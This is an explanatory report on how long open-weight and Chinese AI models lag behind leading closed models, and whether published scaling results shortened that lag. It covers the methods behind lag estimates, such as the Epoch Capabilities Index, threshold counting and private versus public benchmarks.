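# Has publishing AI scaling results helped followers catch up? The measured lag behind leading closed models

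## What is the capability lag, and why might a publication shorten it?

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. People could pay to use it, but OpenAI kept the model itself private. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone who accepted its terms of use could download. TIME, reporting on a study by Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI systems, said Meta's model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a different benchmark, WeirdML, and also found a wait of more than a year.

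The capability lag is the time, in months, between the frontier reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. The frontier is the highest capability of any publicly known model at a given date, and a follower is a developer whose best model is below it. Leading developers have at times published findings on how performance depends on computing power, data and training method. If those publications helped followers, the lag afterwards should be shorter than it would have been without them.

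### Models, followers and what people measure

The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces) private and lets others use the model only through a service, if at all. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which has long set the industry's definition, also asks for the training data and code, and Meta releases neither.

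Followers can be open-weight or closed. Meta was an open-weight follower in 2024. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a comparison limited to open-weight models would leave out Alibaba's best models.

Showing that one model has matched another requires testing both. A benchmark is a standardised test for models. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. Matuschak's study notes, *LLaMa*, list 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. But a single test can mislead. According to the same notes, the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), about a fiftieth the size of the 405B model, beat the original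 GPT-4 on HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. The four months are a lag, while the 8 points are a gap, meaning the difference in score between the frontier and a follower's best model on the same date. Both numbers are only as reliable as the benchmarks used to calculate them, and developers can train on public questions. Some researchers therefore prefer private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones.

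Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, while Matuschak's notes give 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1, nearly twice as much, so a model released later does not necessarily take less compute to train. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so training it takes about 2.4 trillion operations per token, and its total compute corresponds to nearly 16 trillion tokens of text.

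The same paper is the source of the best-known scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss of each one, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. Where size was the only constraint, the results fitted

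L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For compute, spent in the best way, the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

These returns are small, but their regularity made them useful to developers. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer who trusts the curve can estimate the gain from a larger training run before starting it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, predicting its final loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. However, loss is not the same as usefulness, and OpenAI added that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

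### What a follower can learn

A disclosure is the release of a result, a method, access to a model, or model weights that others could learn from. It can show followers that a result is possible, that more compute will improve performance, or how to do the work, and it can also give them the finished model. A single release often does several of these things, but the distinction matters because each helps different followers by different amounts.

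Knowing that something is possible can be enough to redirect a rival's effort. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others see that they can do it too and put a lot of work into it. His clearest example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which performed strongly in a public competition well before DeepMind published the method. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the specific architecture or the training innovations. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the competition's average accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Because the team knew the outline, even this example doesn't show what rivals can do from proof of possibility alone.

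A follower may know that a model works and still doubt that a bigger one would be worth the money. Ben Cottier, who later led the Epoch AI study that TIME reported, examined this in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and eight similar models. He concluded that DeepMind and Google's own AI labs already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3, but seemed to lack the insight that such models were very useful and that the gains from scaling them up were predictable. If he is right, published scaling results would have helped those two followers more than published code.

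Knowing how to do it means knowing the architecture, how to prepare the data, and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training. Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide compute between model size and data. By their exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links that advice to very large models such as GPT-3. Published advice can also be wrong, or at least improvable. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this advice in 2022, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) recounts, and a follower who had trusted the earlier version would have divided its compute badly.

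Cottier estimated that such details have modest value. He thought publishing every hyperparameter of a GPT-3-like model would save a copier 8% of the compute cost (90% confidence interval: 1% to 20%). EleutherAI, an independent research collective, reused GPT-3's published settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and he thought this had saved about a month. Both figures are one researcher's rough judgements and cover only settings, whereas a new training method could be worth far more.

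Publishing the trained model itself spreads capability furthest. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-class model produced in the two years after GPT-3 came from a company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership with one. But after Meta and the BigScience project released the weights of comparable models in 2022, he thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run one on their own equipment. Downloading a model gives someone its capability at once, but not by itself the ability to build the next one. Paid access to a closed model gives less, since the user sees only outputs, though a follower can train its own model on those outputs, which is called distillation.

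A publication can share some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed rivals what GPT-4 could do and that scaling had stayed predictable, but it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

Six disclosures are the main cases for the question of whether followers sped up:

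- the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues (January 2020)
- GPT-3 (May 2020)
- Chinchilla, the model in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (March 2022)
- GPT-4 (March 2023)
- o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through long intermediate steps before it answers (September 2024)
- DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (January 2025)

### Why people disagree about publishing

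The length of the lag matters to governments because it determines how long they have to prepare. In the report that TIME covered, Epoch AI's researchers described the lag as a window in which policymakers and laboratories can assess a new capability before it appears in models anyone can download. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that if the gap between open and closed models grows, regulators can concentrate on the closed developers, who are easier to regulate. If it shrinks, their job is harder, since no central body controls an open model after its release.

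People who want laboratories to withhold scaling results assume that publication speeds followers up. They think this brings more developers into contention, narrows the leader's margin and leaves less time for caution. Cottier, who argues along these lines for Rethink Priorities, ranks algorithmic insights as the most harmful thing a developer is likely to publish, ahead of training data and even the models themselves. He wants the top developers to discuss privately what they should hold back. He estimates that OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held the paper on its Gopher model for nine. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models, though he did not estimate by how much.

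His argument depends on what would have happened to the lag without the disclosure. Cottier guessed that if the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers had stayed unpublished, another developer would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it after six months, with a 90% interval from one month to eighteen. Both camps can cite this estimate, because six months is longer than Epoch AI's recent average for the whole open-weight lag, but it also means the findings would have stayed secret for only half a year. Cottier warned that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

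Those who favour openness often reply that followers would have reached the same results anyway. The most developed version of this argument may be *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay written at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The essay points out that several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, within two months of GPT-3's release. It adds that the developers most eager to scale already push hard enough to run short of computing power, money and trained staff, so getting more people excited speeds up progress less than one might fear. It offers a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

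However, the essay defends publishing what models can and cannot do, along with some details of how people build agents from them. It does not defend publishing training recipes, so it supports releasing scaling results only by analogy. The chain-of-thought example can also support either side, because the people who discovered the trick presumably did so using GPT-3, which OpenAI had already disclosed.

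Another answer is that the lag depends mainly on compute. Ho argues this in an essay for Epoch AI that takes no side on whether laboratories should publish. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Ho doubts that copied ideas can make up for a difference that large. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also learn from what followers publish. But if compute alone determined the lag, leaders with so much more of it should be pulling away. Interconnects, a newsletter sympathetic to open models, notes that many experts expected this, but open models have stayed much closer than they predicted.

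The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Cottier, who wants less disclosure, also found that access to compute was the main constraint on developing GPT-3-like models. DeepMind and Google already had the hardware and were held back by the missing insight, so the same paper could speed up a follower with ample compute by months but barely help one without it. Someone might also accept that publication speeds up followers and still want it for the sake of outside scrutiny. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, gave TIME the example of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator. Critics could search its training data for bias and copyright problems, which they could not do with OpenAI's closed DALL-E.

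## How is a lag in months calculated?

To calculate a lag in months, researchers have to put models from different years on one scale and then decide when a follower has matched the frontier. Reasonable choices at these steps can give lags that differ by months for the same models.

### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark can't compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because every new model scores close to 100% on an easy test and every old model scores close to zero on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which avoids this problem. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

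They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

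Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. They then searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones (by least squares, with a small penalty on large values). The method works despite the missing scores because the benchmarks overlap. If two models have no benchmark in common but each shares one with a third model, the third model links them. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results because they have too few such links. The index has since grown slightly, to 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

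Many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope doesn't affect the fit either. A single score is therefore informative only in comparison with other scores, and two fits are comparable only if they use the same fixed points. The paper gives WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. Those two models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 in the paper, which converts to 125, close to the 126 in Epoch AI's own tables.

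The scores also change between editions. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the score of every model tested on that benchmark. Epoch AI has also switched from least squares, which its *Domain-specific ECI* calls the "previous, frequentist" approach, to a Bayesian method. The new method keeps the same curve but produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value.

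Some revisions are large enough that lags calculated from different editions may not match, even for the same models and dates. Between the May and September 2026 editions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 154.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer on the frontier, because GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released two weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, now has a higher score.

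The curve also assumes that a single number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for about 81% of the variation in results. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A follower can therefore match a leader's ECI and still be well behind it at coding.

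### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is the average of daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The day's lag is the number of days since that date.

Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to judge whether one model is "significantly better" than another, because an ECI score depends partly on which test results happen to be in the data. It draws scores at random from its data, putting each one back before the next draw, so the new data set contains some scores more than once and others not at all. It refits the whole index to the new data and repeats the process many times. If the open-weight model beats the old leader in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI counts it as having caught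 up.

This test is lenient, because a follower can pass while still worse than the leader, as long as the data can't rule out a tie. Epoch AI's average lag is four months under this rule, but six months if the follower's best estimate must be higher than the leader's.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in the Epoch AI table from May. The best closed models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. That was 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out, so under the rule the lag is about five months, based on point estimates.

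Under the 5% rule, the answer depends on which leaders Kimi K2.6 can tie with. The table below uses the May scores.

| Strongest leader that Kimi K2.6 can tie with | Next leader, clearly ahead of it | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | about 5 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | about 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | about 2.5 months |

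Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The overlap is almost complete, but it doesn't establish a tie, because each interval describes one model's score without regard to the other's, and the two scores probably rise and fall together. A refit that makes a shared benchmark look harder, or stretches the top of the scale, will tend to raise both. Both intervals extend about eight points above the estimate and only about three below it, as they would if the scores moved together in this way.

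Suppose, as a made-up example, that each model's score is normally distributed across refits with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two scores vary independently, Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in about a third of the refits and passes the test. If they have a correlation of 0.95, it wins in fewer than 3% and fails. The published intervals would look the same in both cases, so Epoch AI compares the two models within each refit, and readers can't work out the result from the table alone.

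There is a good argument for allowing ties. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026. In May its ECI was 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. The frontier had reached that level when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so on point estimates GLM-5.1's lag was eight months. GLM-5.1's score rose to 150.85 in the September edition of the index, in the data that Epoch AI used to study the frontier's trend. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, so a revision of less than one point cut the lag to 4.6 months. A rule that treats 149.94 and 150.00 as a tie is much less sensitive to such small revisions.

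This leniency always favours the follower, especially when the scores are noisy. If Epoch AI collected more test results and its estimates became more precise, fewer followers would tie with leaders and the measured lag would grow, even though no model had changed. This complicates comparisons over time. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4's 90% interval is about 9 points wide and Gemini 3 Pro's is under 4, so the same 5% rule was probably more lenient towards followers in 2023 than it is now.

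Averaging over days also affects the result. The lag grows by one day every day between releases and drops when a better open-weight model arrives. On point estimates, Kimi K2.6's lag of five months on 20 April would have grown to 6.3 months by 28 May if no better open-weight model had come out. Epoch AI made a similar calculation in October 2025 but averaged over ECI levels instead. It plotted the open and closed frontiers and measured the horizontal distance between them at each score. An average over days gives more weight to long waits between releases, while an average over levels gives more weight to large jumps in score.

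The October version also allowed ties, so it counted DeepSeek-V2 (ECI 125) as having caught up with GPT-4 (ECI 126) after about 14 months. That is two months earlier than the Llama 3.1 match in the study that TIME reported. The average lag in the October version was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. This uncertainty is larger than the difference from the four months that Epoch AI found in May, and some of that difference could also come from the change in method.

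Both calculations can only use models that have an ECI, and some important ones don't. In October, Epoch AI did not have enough results to score two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and it warned that the lag at that time probably looked longer than it was. Epoch AI also notes that the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models, and leaving those out makes the lag look shorter.

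### Counting crossings on each benchmark

*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag without a combined index. It takes 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, and sets thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, so each gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models turn up at several thresholds on one benchmark, the authors count them once. This gives about 110 measurements.

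This method needs no curve-fitting, and it lets the authors keep private and public benchmarks apart. Its main weakness is missing tests. If nobody ran the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, the measured lag keeps growing until somebody tests a later one. The authors reviewed each case and excluded a measurement when an untested model would probably have changed it a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the authors overruled it only to include measurements it had rejected. This is a sensible way to handle patchy data, but someone else could make different judgements and get a somewhat different lag.

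Luck can also distort the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that scored a little above its true ability. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky early crossing, which makes the lag look longer. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this bias but does not correct for it. Epoch AI's 5% rule tends to make the lag look shorter, so the two methods are likely to give somewhat different results even when they use the same benchmarks.

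The two methods also measure slightly different things about each release. Suppose someone set thresholds of 150 and 151 on the ECI itself and used the May scores. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach either. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, which gives a lag of 8.4 months, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151 in November, which gives five. The threshold method records both lags. Epoch AI's method uses only the highest level the open-weight model has reached, so on point estimates it would record five months on the release date. This difference came up when a reader of *How far behind are open models?* asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one benchmark when much more recent closed models had similar scores. A co-author replied that the model was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that had stayed open for about ten months.

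### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

Each lag has to be assigned to either its start date or its end date. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 could count as the lag for September 2024 or for January 2025.

A backward-looking lag is counted from the best follower's release date back to the first frontier model that was as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and calculates the lag as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the lag in cybersecurity the same way, reporting that the best open-weight model scores as high as the closed frontier did six to seven months earlier.

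A forward-looking lag is assigned to the leader's release date and is the time followers will take to match today's frontier. This is usually what people want to know, but nobody can measure it until a follower has caught up. Using only completed cases would make the recent lag look too short. If a closed model crossed a threshold three months ago, the data can include that threshold only if a follower crossed it within three months, so slower cases are left out. *How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking version to avoid this bias, and Epoch AI's daily procedure is also backward-looking.

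The choice affects any comparison of the lag before and after a publication. If a laboratory had published something important in November 2024, the 4.3-month lag would be dated before the publication in the forward-looking version and after it in the backward-looking version.

A backward-looking lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has moved since it first reached the follower's level. yaroslavvb found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

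### Converting points into months

A lag in months and a gap in points are related by the speed of the frontier. If the frontier moves at a steady pace,

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, and the frontier for reasoning models by 14. It fitted a separate straight line for each group, using only the models that led their group when they came out. These were 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The sorting is a little crude, since Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

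If the frontier improves by 6 points a year, a follower 7 points behind has a lag of 14 months. If it improves by 14 points a year, the same gap is a lag of 6 months. So if the frontier and the follower speed up equally, the lag falls by more than half even though the follower is still 7 points behind. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that followers are catching up.

The formula can also be used to check Epoch AI's May estimate of a four-month lag. At 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points should be a lag of nearly seven months. Much of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule, because Epoch AI allows ties when it calculates the lag but uses only the point estimates to calculate the gap. Without ties, its estimate of the lag is six months, which fits the 8-point gap much better.

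When the frontier's rate of progress changes, the backward-looking lag adjusts gradually. If a follower is 7 points behind a frontier that has been gaining 6 points a year, and both suddenly start gaining 14 points a year, the gap stays at 7 points. The lag, however, falls from 14 months to 10 months after three months, and to 6 months after six months. On a graph of the lag, this would look like half a year of rapid catching up.

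Now suppose that only the frontier speeds up, and the follower continues at 6 points a year. After 14 months, the gap has grown from 7 points to more than 16. The backward-looking lag is still 14 months, because the follower has only been passing levels that the frontier reached before the frontier sped up. The forward-looking lag has more than doubled, to nearly 33 months if the follower never speeds up, an increase of more than a year that the backward-looking lag doesn't show.

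The frontier sped up, and Epoch AI dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. A shorter lag after that release could mean that followers learned from o1, or only that they matched the frontier's faster pace. To tell whether they gained ground, we also need to know the gap in points.

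## How far behind are follower models, and how has that changed?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best follower models four to eight months behind the frontier. Followers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, so the lag is shorter than it was in early 2024. Researchers disagree about how the lag has changed since January 2025, because it has grown on some measures and shrunk on others.

Epoch AI has published several of the main estimates, and two government bodies have tested models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Later that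 month, the two bodies jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on Moonshot's newest model.

| Source | Published | Period or model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's study reported by TIME | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | benchmark scores | about 16 months to match GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, open-weight against closed | 3.5 months on average; 7 points |
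| Epoch AI | undated | since 2023 | ECI, Chinese against US | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI, open-weight against closed | 4 months on average; 8 points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | latest open-weight models | 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months on private ones, 4 to 6 on public ones |
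| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | benchmarks in four fields | about 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | cybersecurity tasks | well behind, no figure in months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

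CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in ability to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The months in the table are based on those closed models' release dates. CAISI began evaluating Chinese models in 2025. It first found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, in an evaluation published by its parent agency, NIST. That November, it found the same for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model.

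Some rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results barely changed for the period since July 2024, but before that the Chinese lag was notably longer.

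### Why estimates for the same period differ

The lags of 16 months in the first row and 3.5 months in the second cover overlapping periods, but both can be right, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. It came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, and was the first open-weight model to reach GPT-4's level. Epoch AI also rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which was only a month old.

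This could happen because the frontier had hardly moved. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130. A follower that reached GPT-4's level needed only four more points to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 scores 128, so it ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet only under Epoch AI's lenient rule. On point estimates, its lag was 2.3 months, counted from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which is still far less than 16 months.

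The average lag also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's October figure of 3.5 months is an average over ECI levels, so the long wait for followers to match GPT-4 counts only at levels close to 126. Its comparison of China and the United States, which gives 7 months, averages over days instead, so the same wait counts for 14 months of the record. In both calculations, followers first caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, after about 14 months. The Chinese comparison also uses a different rule for ties, treating two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other.

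Neither average describes the lag at a particular moment well. When Epoch AI published the Chinese comparison, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which scores above o3 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, came out in January 2026. That nine-month lag is longer than either average.

The average gap rose from 7 points in October 2025 to 8 in May 2026, well within the earlier figure's 90% interval of 0 to 14.

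### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. It attributes the difference to developers of open-weight models failing to filter test questions out of their training data, training for the tests, or both, which makes the lag on public benchmarks look too short. It also speculates that the lag is longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

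CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence on this point because it compares one model's results on two sets of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own set, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

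The gap between the models varies widely by test. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, then the best American model in CAISI's comparison. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI combined all nine benchmarks into a single rating, which was 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

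But secrecy may not explain all of this. CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, produced a gap just as wide, 32% against 71%. The mathematics problems were too easy for both models to reveal a large difference. Private tests are often newer and harder, and often cover different skills, so some of the extra lag on them may reflect the kind of task. *How far behind are open models?* has the same problem, because reasoning tests show the longest lag of any category in it, but all three are private.

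The choice of test changes the lag of a single model by several months:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
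| CAISI's overall rating | about 8 months | about 6 months |

Between these two releases, the lag grew by about a month on the Artificial Analysis index but shrank by two months on CAISI's ratings.

Several flaws in the data probably exaggerate the difference in lag between public and private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of the problems. Closed developers also receive the semi-private ARC questions through their own services whenever somebody tests their models. Any advantage from this access would make closed models cross thresholds earlier and lengthen the lag on private tests. Many scores on public tests come from the developers themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this is true of every open-weight model that set a new mark, which could make the lag on public tests too short.

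Hosting is another possible source of error. To keep private questions away from Chinese developers, testers often run the models through other companies that promise not to store the data. Bugs in those companies' software can lower a model's scores unnoticed, which would also make the lag on private tests look longer. To avoid this, CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It still found a lag of eight months. This single check on short questions doesn't rule out faults on longer tasks, but it makes bad hosting an unlikely explanation for most of the lag.

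### Has the lag grown or shrunk since January 2025?

According to *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In the series that yaroslavvb built from the Artificial Analysis index, the lag instead peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released models in quick succession.

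In the first study, the lag has grown on public benchmarks as well as private ones, so training for public tests cannot be the whole explanation. The two sets share no benchmarks, which is some reason to think the growth is real.

Retrospective scoring probably explains part of the conflict. Artificial Analysis applies the current version of its index to every model, including those from 2023 and 2024. The index uses tests that are hard for today's models, so older models all score low and small differences determine their ranking. yaroslavvb warns that the order of the weakest models is noisy. This can lengthen or shorten any given model's measured lag, but it seems to have lengthened the lag at the peak.

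yaroslavvb's series matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from early 2024. But in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3 scores 132 on the ECI and Claude 3 Opus scores 127. The first closed models to pass DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI were o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, which makes its lag about three and a half months. If this estimate is closer to the truth, the lag fell from a much lower peak than yaroslavvb's series suggests.

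The index's content may also make the recent lag look shorter. scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight. Such tasks are easy to train on with reinforcement learning, so a follower that concentrates on them can come close to the leaders on this index and still be further behind elsewhere. The threshold method in *How far behind are open models?* lengthens the measured lag instead, because it counts every long-standing gap that a follower closes.

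AISI's results support the view that the lag has shrunk, at least in hacking. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found lags of 4 to 7 months. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

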